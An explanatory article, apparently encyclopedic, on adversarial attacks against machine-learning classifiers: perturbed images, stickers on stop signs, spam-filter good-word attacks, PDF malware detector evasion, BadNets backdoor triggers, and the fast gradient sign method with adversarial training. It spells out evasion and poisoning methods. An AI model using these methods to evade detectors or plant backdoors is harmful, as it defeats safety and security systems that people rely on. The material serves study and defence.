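# Adversarial perturbation attacks and the other ways to fool a neural network

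## How a neural network classifies and where an attacker can interfere

In an adversarial perturbation attack, the attacker takes an input that a neural network handles correctly, such as a photograph, and changes it within a stated limit until the network gives a wrong answer. The attacker does not change the network. Other ways to fool a network include meaningless images, visible stickers, corrupted training data, altered weights and instructions hidden in text.

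*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks issued by the US standards agency NIST, puts the literature at more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. The field's central term is "adversarial example", which in the broad sense means any input that an attacker designed to make a model err. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses that sense and notes that many papers use a narrower one, in which the input must be a slightly changed copy of something the model gets right.

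### From pixels to a label

In a car that reads stop signs, a camera behind the windshield takes a picture, software finds the sign, crops it and scales it to a fixed size, and a neural network classifies it. More software then shows the sign on the dashboard or acts on it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of such systems in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States.

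The network in the middle is a classifier, a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a label from a fixed set. A color picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high comes to 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. In the usual 8-bit format each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. The list passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds some further learned numbers called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function φ to every result. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, layer i computes

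aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ₋₁ is the output of the layer before. A final formula, the softmax, turns the last list into positive numbers that add up to one, with one number for each possible label. These are the confidence scores, and the label with the highest score is the answer.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built a classifier of this kind for 17 common American road signs. It labeled 91% of its test pictures correctly. They then put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. From 10 feet away, straight on, the network gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.77 and the runner-up 0.04. From 5 feet away and a little to one side, it gave "Speed Limit 45" only 0.39 and "Stop" 0.30, but software that uses only the top label would treat both cases the same.

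A high confidence score does not rule out an attack. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network that reads handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered to fool it, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

Some models now do more than assign one label to one image crop. The driving models in the *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) use six camera views at once and answer questions in words rather than choosing from a fixed list.

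### The loss and its two gradients

A training program finds the weights using the loss, a score of how wrong the network is on a given picture. A common choice of loss is the negative natural logarithm of the confidence in the right label. A confidence of 0.95 in "Stop" gives a loss of about 0.05. In the sticker experiment, the confidence in "Stop" was 0.30 from 5 feet and 0.05 from 15 feet, which gives losses of about 1.2 and 3.0.

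The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list of slopes, one for each of the network's weights, which often number in the millions. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with more pictures.

The same loss also has a gradient with respect to the input. It is calculated with the weights held fixed and has one slope for each of the 3,072 numbers in the picture. An attacker who has this gradient knows whether raising or lowering each number pushes the network toward a mistake. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the slopes for training, also computes these efficiently.

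Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, write the two problems in nearly the same form. With θ for the weights, x for the picture, y for its correct label and δ for the change that the attacker adds:

- Training: choose θ to make loss(θ, x, y) as small as possible.
- Attack: keep θ fixed and choose δ, from a permitted set of changes, to make loss(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible.

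The comparison also explains why a well-trained network can still be fooled. Training lowers the average loss over ordinary pictures, and that average does not include the worst picture somebody could construct close to an ordinary one. Mądry and colleagues conclude that the weakness is not really surprising.

### Training, deployment and the openings in each

Training changes a network's weights. A careful developer then measures the network's accuracy on a validation set, which consists of labeled pictures held back from training. In deployment, the weights stay fixed and the network receives new pictures.

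An attacker who can reach the training stage may add pictures to the training data, alter existing ones, or change their labels. An attacker may also be able to tamper with the weights, since many developers do not do all their own training. Gu and colleagues describe developers who rent the work from a cloud service or download a finished network and adapt it. In either case, a dishonest supplier could set the weights as it pleased and still deliver a network that passes the accuracy check.

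Once the network is in use, the attacker can change its input. Changing the numbers sent from the camera to the network requires access to the car's electronics, but anyone who can get to the intersection can change the scene in front of the camera. An attacker can use paint or stickers, and *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) also lists attacks with lasers and with shadows, and one that puts a translucent sticker over the camera's lens.

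The remaining target is the system around the model: the programs that crop and scale the picture, the libraries they call, and the computer they run on. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform to ordinary computer security, but they count tampering with the learning algorithm's source code as an attack on machine learning. The surrounding software can also hinder an attack even if no one designed it to. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped their pictures by hand, their best sticker design made the network classify the sign as "Speed Limit 45" every time in stationary tests. When they cropped more or less at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the rate fell to 70%.

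### Five ways to fool the sign reader

An attacker can change a picture too slightly for a person to notice, as Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* to make a network label a stop sign as a yield sign. An attacker can also put stickers on the sign itself, and those of Eykholt and colleagues still worked in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled from a moving car. Even a meaningless picture can be given a confident label. Mądry and colleagues show patches of random noise, each adjusted by a single gradient step, that a network classifies as "airplane" with at least 50% confidence, and the method is not specific to airplanes. Malicious training can also teach a network to respond to a pattern that serves as a hidden trigger. Gu and colleagues used a yellow Post-it note to trigger a wrong answer from a network that had lost less than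 1% of its accuracy on clean signs. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can also knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

Stickers still fool more recent networks. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested four standard networks, two of them newer transformer models, on a real Speed Limit 35 sign with two printed bars covering about 19% of it. Each network classified the sign from four distances, and 6 of the 16 readings were correct. The sample is tiny and the farthest photograph was taken from under five meters, so the exact rate means little.

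The evidence is mixed on whether a wrong label changes what a car does. Wang and colleagues tested published sticker attacks on four car models sold in the United States, trying to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from them. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, although the attacks that did work could work every time.

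They trace much of the gap to a memory in the surrounding software. Once the system has detected a sign, it keeps that sign on record until the car has passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when the system might detect it. If there are 20 such moments, independent of one another, and the stickers have a 90% chance of working at each one, the sign stays hidden throughout in only about 12% of approaches. The same memory helps an attacker who wants a false sign to appear, because a trick with a 10% chance of working at each moment will register at least once in about 88% of approaches.

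*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a later experiment that fits that pattern. The attack aimed to make a sign appear, and the dashboards of two production cars showed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of runs. The low success rate for hiding signs is therefore weak evidence that these systems are safe from false ones.

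### What the attacker wants and knows

Any figure of this kind depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong answer, such as "Speed Limit 45" for a stop sign, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. An untargeted attacker raises the loss for the correct label, and a targeted attacker lowers the loss for the chosen label, which is usually harder. With the random cropping described above, the stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time and some wrong label 90% of the time. The 90% figure may matter more to a driver.

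In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the model's internals but can usually submit inputs and see the outputs. In the black-box attack described by Papernot and colleagues, the attacker sees only the predicted label, without any confidence scores.

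Rather than a wrong answer, some attackers want information, such as whether a certain person's record was in the training data, or enough detail about the model to copy it. Others want to slow the system down with inputs chosen to use as much computing time and energy as possible. Vassilev and colleagues class the first as attacks on privacy and the second as attacks on availability, and separate both from attacks on integrity, which make a model's output wrong. Privacy and availability attacks don't depend on fooling the network, so they don't belong in a comparison of ways to fool one.

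### What marks out a perturbation attack

An attack that aims at wrong output is a perturbation attack if it starts from a particular input that the network handles correctly, limits how far the altered version may lie from that input, and leaves the training data, the weights and the surrounding software alone. The limit is usually a maximum (the budget, written ε) on the size of the change, measured by a norm.

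| Way of fooling the sign reader | Starting point | Limit on the change | Model untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible pixel change | A picture of a stop sign | Too small to see | Yes |
| Stickers | A real stop sign | Confined to the sign, but plainly visible | Yes |
| Nonsense picture | None that means anything | None needed | Yes |
| Hidden trigger | A real stop sign | Whatever the trigger requires | No |
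| Knocked-over sign | A real stop sign | None | Yes |

An attack must start from an input that the network classifies correctly. Eykholt and colleagues, for example, count a success only if the network also classifies the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle. Without that check, the ordinary mistakes of a classifier that is right 91% of the time would be counted as successful attacks.

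A backdoor trigger can look much like a sticker attack, since both involve something stuck on a sign. Gu and colleagues distinguish them by whether the attacker has tampered with the model. Ordinary adversarial inputs exploit what they call bugs in non-malicious models, and the attacker has to find a pattern that happens to work. With a backdoor, the attacker first plants the flaw in the model and can then choose almost any pattern to trigger it, including an inconspicuous one.

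The stickers in the table are hard to categorize. Eykholt and colleagues treat them as a perturbation, with some reason, because their algorithm starts from a real sign, penalizes the size of the change, and uses a mask to keep it on the sign's surface. Gilmer and colleagues respond that the result is far from subtle. It fits the usual rules only if one counts how many pixels changed and ignores how much each changed. They also doubt that a vandal at an intersection would accept any such limit, since covering the sign with a bag would also work.

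## 2004 to 2013: spam filters and the first classification of attacks

Spammers were fooling machine-learning filters years before anyone altered a photograph to fool a deep network. According to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), early filters worked well until spammers began inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Filter designers adapted, and spammers found new tricks. In their history of the field, *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli count these doctored emails as the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters.

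### How a linear filter adds up words

A linear filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. In naive Bayes, the standard method for spam at the time, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, so words typical of spam get positive weights and words typical of legitimate mail get negative ones.

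Suppose that "free" has a weight of +2.0 and "winner" +1.5, and that the threshold is 2.5. A message with both words scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds "meeting" (−0.7) and "thesis" (−0.6):

2.0 + 1.5 − 0.7 − 0.6 = 2.2

The message now passes. The offer is intact, and the recipient merely finds two irrelevant words at the bottom.

Spammers can also disguise a bad word. If the spammer writes "fr3e" and the filter has no weight for that spelling, the original message loses 2.0 points and scores 1.5. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives "vi@gra" as an example from real spam. A linear filter is especially vulnerable to these tricks because a word's weight does not depend on the rest of the message, so spammers can reuse a good word in every message they send.

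Dalvi and colleagues modeled this contest as a game with costs on both sides. The spammer gains something when a message gets through, but each change to the message has a cost. If every disguise that would work costs more than the gain, the spammer leaves the message unchanged.

They tried the game on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. A filter that anticipated the spammer's best move cut these figures to 93 and 164, respectively. This improvement depended on the generous assumptions that the simulated spammer knew the original filter perfectly and did not know that anyone had changed it.

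The spammer and the filter never reached a stable state over more rounds of added words. When the spammer overused certain words, the filter began to count them as signs of spam. The spammer then dropped them, and the filter went back to treating them as innocent.

### Finding good words without seeing the weights

A real spammer rarely knows a filter's weights. To find out how much that matters, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labeled, one using naive Bayes and the other using maximum entropy, which chooses the weights that best predict the labels. They estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

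| Spammer's method | Test messages (naive Bayes / maximum entropy) | Words needed (naive Bayes / maximum entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| Compare word frequencies in public texts and in spam | 0 / 0 | 112 / 149 |
| Test words until enough good ones turn up | 3,083 / 4,262 | 59 / 20 |
| Test words to find the best ones | 61,982 / 68,987 | 29 / 9 |

Adding random dictionary words to an email made it look more like spam to a filter, because spammers had already used so many of them in their messages.

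To test words, the spammer needs an account behind the filter. The spammer starts with a legitimate message and, one word at a time, removes its words and adds words from a spam message until the filter blocks it. The blocked message is just over the spam threshold. The spammer then adds dictionary words to this message, testing each one separately, and any word that gets the message through the filter is a good word.

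The more accurate filter was easier to beat in this way. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary use, but it gave some words very large weights, and a spammer who found those words needed only nine of them. Biggio and Roli report that designers were already trying to spread the weights more evenly before 2010, so that a spammer would have to change more words.

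Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only effective remedy. With the best word lists, the attack cut by 87% the amount of spam that the naive Bayes filter blocked, and left the maximum entropy filter blocking almost none. After retraining on doctored messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. The test was preliminary, and retraining helps only if the filter's owner can do it faster than spammers can find new words.

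A companion study, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), measured how far a spammer has to depart from his preferred message to get past a filter. Each word added or disguised counts as one change, and the attacker looks for the version with the fewest changes that the filter will accept. The median was 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. This setup already has a starting point and a measure of distance, as a perturbation attack does, but the attacker minimizes the distance instead of staying within a fixed limit.

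In 2005, according to Biggio and Roli, spammers also began putting their text inside attached images, where filters that read only text could not find it. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. The noise was meant to defeat the filters, so it did not matter that people could see it.

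### Three axes for sorting attacks

By 2006 there were enough of these attacks to need a classification. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified them along three axes. Their main example was a system that detects intrusions into a computer network.

The influence axis classifies attacks by whether they alter training. Causative attacks do so through the training data. Exploratory attacks leave training unchanged and use other means, such as sending inputs to the trained system and observing its responses.

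The security violation axis classifies attacks by the harm they cause. In an integrity attack, hostile input passes as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the system becomes effectively unusable. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy to this axis, as did the later NIST classification.

Specificity is a continuous scale from targeted attacks, where the attacker wants errors on one input or a small set, to indiscriminate attacks, where any error in a broad class will do. "Targeted" here refers to the choice of input, whereas in the road-sign attacks it refers to the choice of wrong answer. Spam gives the attacker no such choice, because a filter can misclassify it only as legitimate email.

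The message with "meeting" and "thesis" in it is an exploratory attack because the spammer has not touched the filter's training, and an integrity attack because spam gets through. Its specificity depends on the spammer's aim. A spammer who must deliver one particular message is near the targeted end, while one who sends a million advertisements and is content for any of them to arrive is near the indiscriminate end.

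Huang and colleagues describe two attacks on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, that belong to other categories in the scheme. In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that contain a huge number of ordinary words. After training on these emails as spam, the filter treats those words as signs of spam and begins to block legitimate mail. The victim may well switch the filter off, which lets the attacker's advertisements in. In the focused attack, the attacker sends emails with words likely to appear in one particular email, such as a customer's order to a competitor, so that the filter will block that email when it arrives.

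| Axis | Good-word attack | Dictionary attack | Focused attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Exploratory | Causative | Causative |
| Security violation | Integrity | Availability | Availability |
| Specificity | Depends on the spammer | Indiscriminate | Targeted |

Barreno and colleagues also calculated how much bad data one simple causative attack requires. Their detector represents normal activity as a ball centered on the average of all past data, and it flags anything outside the ball. The attacker wants it to accept a certain point that lies outside. To achieve this, the attacker keeps submitting data at the edge of the ball nearest that point, and each retraining drags the center a little closer. If the detector starts with N honest data points, moving the center by D times the ball's radius takes at least

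N(eᴰ − 1)

attack points. A shift of one radius therefore takes about 1.7 times as many points as the honest data, and a shift of three radii about 19 times as many. The price of this protection is a detector that adapts more and more slowly to honest changes, because it never discards old data.

The 2006 classification used the terms "causative" and "exploratory" rather than "poisoning" and "evasion." Huang and colleagues used the latter two terms in 2011, and Biggio and Roli later gave them as the more common names for causative and exploratory attacks. But evasion corresponds more closely to the exploratory integrity attack, because an attacker who probes a model to learn about its training data is making an exploratory attack without evading anything.

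### The hope that nonlinear classifiers were safer

If linear filters failed because each word had a fixed weight, a classifier without fixed weights might do better. Biggio and Roli recall that this idea was becoming more popular around 2010. An experiment in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) seemed to support it.

Šrndić and Laskov's detector classified PDF files by how their parts were arranged, not by their content. For example, instructions to run a script when the file opens are typical of malicious files, and metadata is typical of harmless ones. The classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between their training examples. A linear SVM scores a file with a weighted sum, as the spam filters did. They also used a nonlinear version with a radial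 basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores a file by its closeness to individual training examples, so its boundary can be curved.

To attack the detector, Šrndić and Laskov took the file it most confidently classified as harmless and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious examples. The linear SVM's detection rate fell to about 50%. The RBF version missed 28 of the 5,000 before the attack and 30 afterward, an increase of 0.04% of the examples, although the paper prints 0.025%. Šrndić and Laskov said they had no rigorous explanation for the RBF version's robustness, but suggested that its nonlinear transformation was hard to invert.

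Their ten-week trial on newly submitted files was less reassuring. In one week the detector missed 37% of the malicious files, mainly because 1,842 of them shared a single structure that fell just on the benign side of the boundary. The detector caught a larger group of files that had the same structure plus 11 more elements. Evidently the nonlinear boundary had weak spots that were hard to find by copying one harmless file.

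Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013) showed in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb* that a technique they called reverse mimicry could easily defeat detectors that classify a PDF by its structure. They tested it on several detectors with real files.

### Following the gradient

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, found a general way to look for the weak spots. Their targets compute a score g(x) for an input x, with positive scores for malicious inputs and negative scores for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious file x₀ that the classifier catches, the attacker solves

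minimize g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where d measures the distance between the two versions and d_max is the budget. The attacker computes the gradient of g with respect to the input, takes a small step against it, recalculates, and steps again. If a step goes over the budget, the algorithm moves x back to the edge of the permitted region. The search ends when further steps no longer help.

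For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same everywhere. For an RBF SVM or a neural network, it varies from point to point, but the attacker can still compute it at each step without inverting the nonlinear transformation.

Biggio and colleagues also have the attacker push the score as low as the budget allows, because the defender could shift the threshold slightly and catch a file that scores just below zero.

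The search sometimes gets stuck where the score hardly changes, or enters a region with almost no training data, where the classifier's output is unpredictable. Biggio and colleagues therefore added an optional mimicry term, which rewards versions of x that resemble known legitimate examples. This term can lengthen the search path, but it gives the search a direction where the gradient of g is nearly zero.

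They tested the method on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs, using half of the files for training and half for testing. The features were counts of about 100 keywords from the files' structure. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any. Each classifier's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files.

The attack almost always evaded the linear SVM with only 5 to 10 added keywords. Evading the RBF SVM took more added keywords, and the attack succeeded more often with the mimicry term. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because their scores were nearly flat over large regions, so the search stopped after a few steps. With the mimicry term, the attack evaded them as well.

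The attack also worked without full knowledge of the real classifier. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on just 100 files labeled by the real classifier, then attacked the substitute. Without the mimicry term, the resulting files got past the real classifier only slightly less often than files made with full knowledge of it. Barreno and colleagues note that John Graham-Cumming had proposed a similar attack on spam filters in 2004, in which the attacker trains a second filter on the first one's output and uses it to find good words.

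The 2013 PDF test was small and did not attack Šrndić and Laskov's detector, which used different features. But according to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient method and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. Their earlier result had shown only that an attack suited to linear classifiers did badly against a nonlinear one.

In their one demonstration with images, Biggio and colleagues altered a handwritten 3 until a classifier read it as a 7. They limited the total change to the equivalent of about 6 gray levels out of 255 per pixel. The altered digit looked only faintly like a 7 without the mimicry term, but adding the term produced a visible blend of the two digits. Biggio and Roli later described this as an attack on nonlinear classifiers, but the original paper used a linear SVM.

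### Attackers with something to deliver

This early work was about attackers who already existed and had something to gain, so researchers could ask how much effort an attack was worth. Lowd and Meek judged that sending 100,000 test emails would be reasonable to get 10 million messages past a filter, but that even 10,000 test emails might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

The altered input also had to serve the attacker's purpose. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that a spammer would not change an email so much that it no longer helped to sell the product. A malicious PDF still has to open and run its exploit. Removing an object can corrupt the file, so both PDF studies let the attacker add material but not delete it. Huang and colleagues note that attackers must also send a real email or file, and may find it hard to build one with the exact features they have calculated.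 Šrndić and Laskov avoided that problem in their main test by altering the lists of features instead of the files.

In these studies, distance stood for the attacker's effort or for the loss of a message's selling power. The change did not have to be invisible, so a spammer could append a hundred strange words if people still read the offer. Later research on images mostly stopped considering the attacker's effort and whether the altered input still served the attacker's purpose, and instead required that a person not notice the change. Biggio and Roli attribute this difference to the purpose of the work by Szegedy and colleagues that began the image research. That work aimed to understand what deep networks had learned, so it looked for the smallest change that would alter an answer. Biggio and Roli argue that an attacker who is free to make larger changes would use that freedom to make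 the network as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

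## 2013 to 2018: small perturbations that change a deep network's answer

In 2013, researchers studying deep networks often picked one unit in a late layer and collected the pictures that activated it most. If most of the pictures showed white flowers, they concluded that the unit detected white flowers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues did the same with random combinations of units in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and the pictures had just as much in common.

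"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) also examined how a network behaves on pictures almost identical to one it classifies correctly. Changes too small to see made the tested networks give different answers. A network that does well on new pictures ought to keep its answer, because such a small change cannot turn a dog into an ostrich. The paper called the altered pictures "adversarial examples", which is the narrow sense of the term.

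### The nearest picture with a wrong label

For a picture x and a wrong label l of their choice, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that makes the network answer l:

minimize ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f gives the network's label, ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the last condition keeps every value between black and white. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they solved an easier problem:

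minimize c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is for the wrong label l, as in any targeted attack, and the constant c controls how strongly distance from the original picture is penalized. They ran L-BFGS, a standard optimization algorithm that uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing, with different values of c to find a close picture that the network labeled l. The method would find the nearest such picture if the loss had a single valley, but a deep network's loss has many, so the result is an approximation.

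"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported small perturbations that changed the network's answer for every picture tested, in every network tested. One of these networks was AlexNet, which sorts photographs from the large ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. The average distortion over 64 photographs was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than 2 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness. AlexNet labeled all the altered photographs in the paper's illustration "ostrich".

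More detailed tests used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Changes with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. With random noise about 16 times as large, which made the digits hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%. The damage evidently depended much more on the direction of the change than on its size.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers of weights could magnify a change. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. Although a low product would have ruled out harmful small changes, this high one does not prove that they exist.

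### Errors that carry from one network to another

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether such changes exploit only the quirks of a single network, left over from its random starting weights. They altered images of digits to fool one network and gave them to others. The table shows the error rates for four of their six models. The autoencoder's first layer had learned to reconstruct digits before they added a classifier on top.

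| Digits altered to fool | Linear classifier | Small network (100 units per layer) | Larger network (200 units per layer) | Autoencoder with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 100% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Small network | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Larger network | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder with classifier | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| None (random noise of size 0.1) | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

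The linear classifier already misread 6.7% of the unaltered digits, so its column slightly overstates the effect. The small and larger networks made no mistakes on the unaltered digits, even when random noise larger than the adversarial changes was added. Their error rates of 6.6% and 20.3% on digits altered to fool each other therefore show a real but modest carry-over. Digits altered to fool another linear classifier, trained with a heavy penalty on large weights, gave these two networks error rates of 48.1% and 47%. But that classifier was harder to fool, and the changes to its digits were more than twice as large.

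The errors carried over even between networks with no training data in common. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST. When they altered digits to fool one network, the other misclassified 5.9% of them, compared with 2.4% of digits with random noise of similar size. When they increased the size of the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. This property, called transfer, later allowed attacks on networks whose gradients the attacker cannot compute.

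### Three norms and two forms of the problem

A norm turns a change to a picture into a single number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three in common use:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed, regardless of how much.
- L2 is the straight-line distance that Szegedy and colleagues used.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many others changed.

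They can rank the same changes in opposite orders, as these three changes to a 784-pixel digit show:

| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 49 pixels change by half the scale | 49 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Every pixel changes by a tenth of the scale | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Carlini and Wagner note that none of the norms used to measure perturbations perfectly matches what people see, and they leave the search for a better measure to others. Researchers later disputed whether a small norm has much to do with security.

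With a norm chosen, the attacker can look for the smallest change that works:

minimize ‖δ‖, subject to the network giving x + δ a wrong label

or fix a budget ε and look for the greatest loss within it:

maximize loss(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Lowd and Meek's spammer looked for the smallest change that would fool the filter, while the PDF attacker of Biggio and colleagues had a limit on how much it could change a file. For a network that labels pictures, the first problem gives a distance for each picture, which is the size of the smallest change that fools the network. When the change is limited, researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network still labels correctly when an attacker may change each one by up to ε.

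The two forms would agree if the attack were perfect, because an image withstands every perturbation within a budget of ε exactly when its nearest misclassified neighbor is farther away than ε. Real attacks miss some of these neighbors, so both measurements overestimate the network's robustness.

The budget also has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the pixel range can turn any picture a uniform gray. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.7, which no classifier could achieve against a competent attack.

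### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered among ordinary pictures, as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. The pockets would be so improbable that test pictures almost never fall into them, yet almost every picture would have one nearby. Others attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

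Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks were too linear. Their argument starts with a weighted sum like a spam filter's:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If the attacker adds a change η, the score moves by w·η. Suppose that no input may change by more than ε. The attacker does best to move every input by the full ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, so that η = ε·sign(w). Every term then adds to the score, and the total movement is

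ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. The L∞ size of the change is ε however many inputs there are, but its effect grows with n.

A color picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 values. Suppose that each weight has a size of 0.01 and that each value may change by 1/255, a single gray level. The aligned change moves the score by

(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

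If the attacker picks each sign by tossing a coin, most of the terms cancel out, and the typical movement is

(1/255) × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.015

The aligned change is nearly 400 times as effective, which is why heavy random noise caused far fewer errors on the MNIST digits than a faint change in the right direction. If the score is the difference between two labels' values before the softmax, a shift of 5.9 multiplies the odds between them by about 365.

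Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues note that designers choose layers that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. Close to a given picture, then, the loss should rise and fall roughly along a straight slope:

loss(x + η) ≈ loss(x) + η·∇ₓloss(x)

The input gradient ∇ₓloss now plays the part of the weights w, and the same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

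x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

The attack needs only one gradient computation, while L-BFGS needs many. On a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, where the formula is exact, a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The same method and budget produced the 89.4% error rate mentioned earlier for a digit-reading network. People can still easily read MNIST digits after changes of a quarter of the scale, because the digits are almost purely black and white.

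To test their linear theory against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily along the gradient-sign direction and tracked the network's scores. The wrong answers filled one long stretch of the line. Linearity would also help explain transfer. If different networks learn roughly the same linear function, a change in a direction that fools one will tend to fool another. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network and an RBF network, which judges by closeness. Goodfellow and colleagues say that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

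The RBF network also bears on the old hope that nonlinear classifiers are safer. It misread 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those misreadings was only 1.2%, low enough to signal a likely error. Goodfellow and colleagues could not build a good classifier with this property, because deeper networks with enough of this kind of nonlinearity made too many errors even on their training data.

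### Adversarial training with a one-step attack

A fast attack made it practical to train a network on attacked pictures. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this with their own method on a small MNIST network and brought its ordinary test error below 1.2%, from about 1.6% with a standard penalty on large weights, but L-BFGS was too slow for large experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the usual loss with an equal mix of two:

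½·loss(θ, x, y) + ½·loss(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓ loss), y)

The program makes new altered digits at every step, so they always target the current weights. The error rate on FGSM digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger version of the network reached about 0.78%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate on FGSM digits at 86% to 90%.

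When the trained network made a mistake, it was still 81.4% confident on average. A more serious problem is that the 17.9% error rate measures its resistance only to FGSM, the one-step attack it had trained on. Mądry and colleagues later found that, when large perturbations were allowed, networks trained this way had learned to recognize only the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces, and an attack that took several steps defeated them.

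### DeepFool: the distance to the boundary

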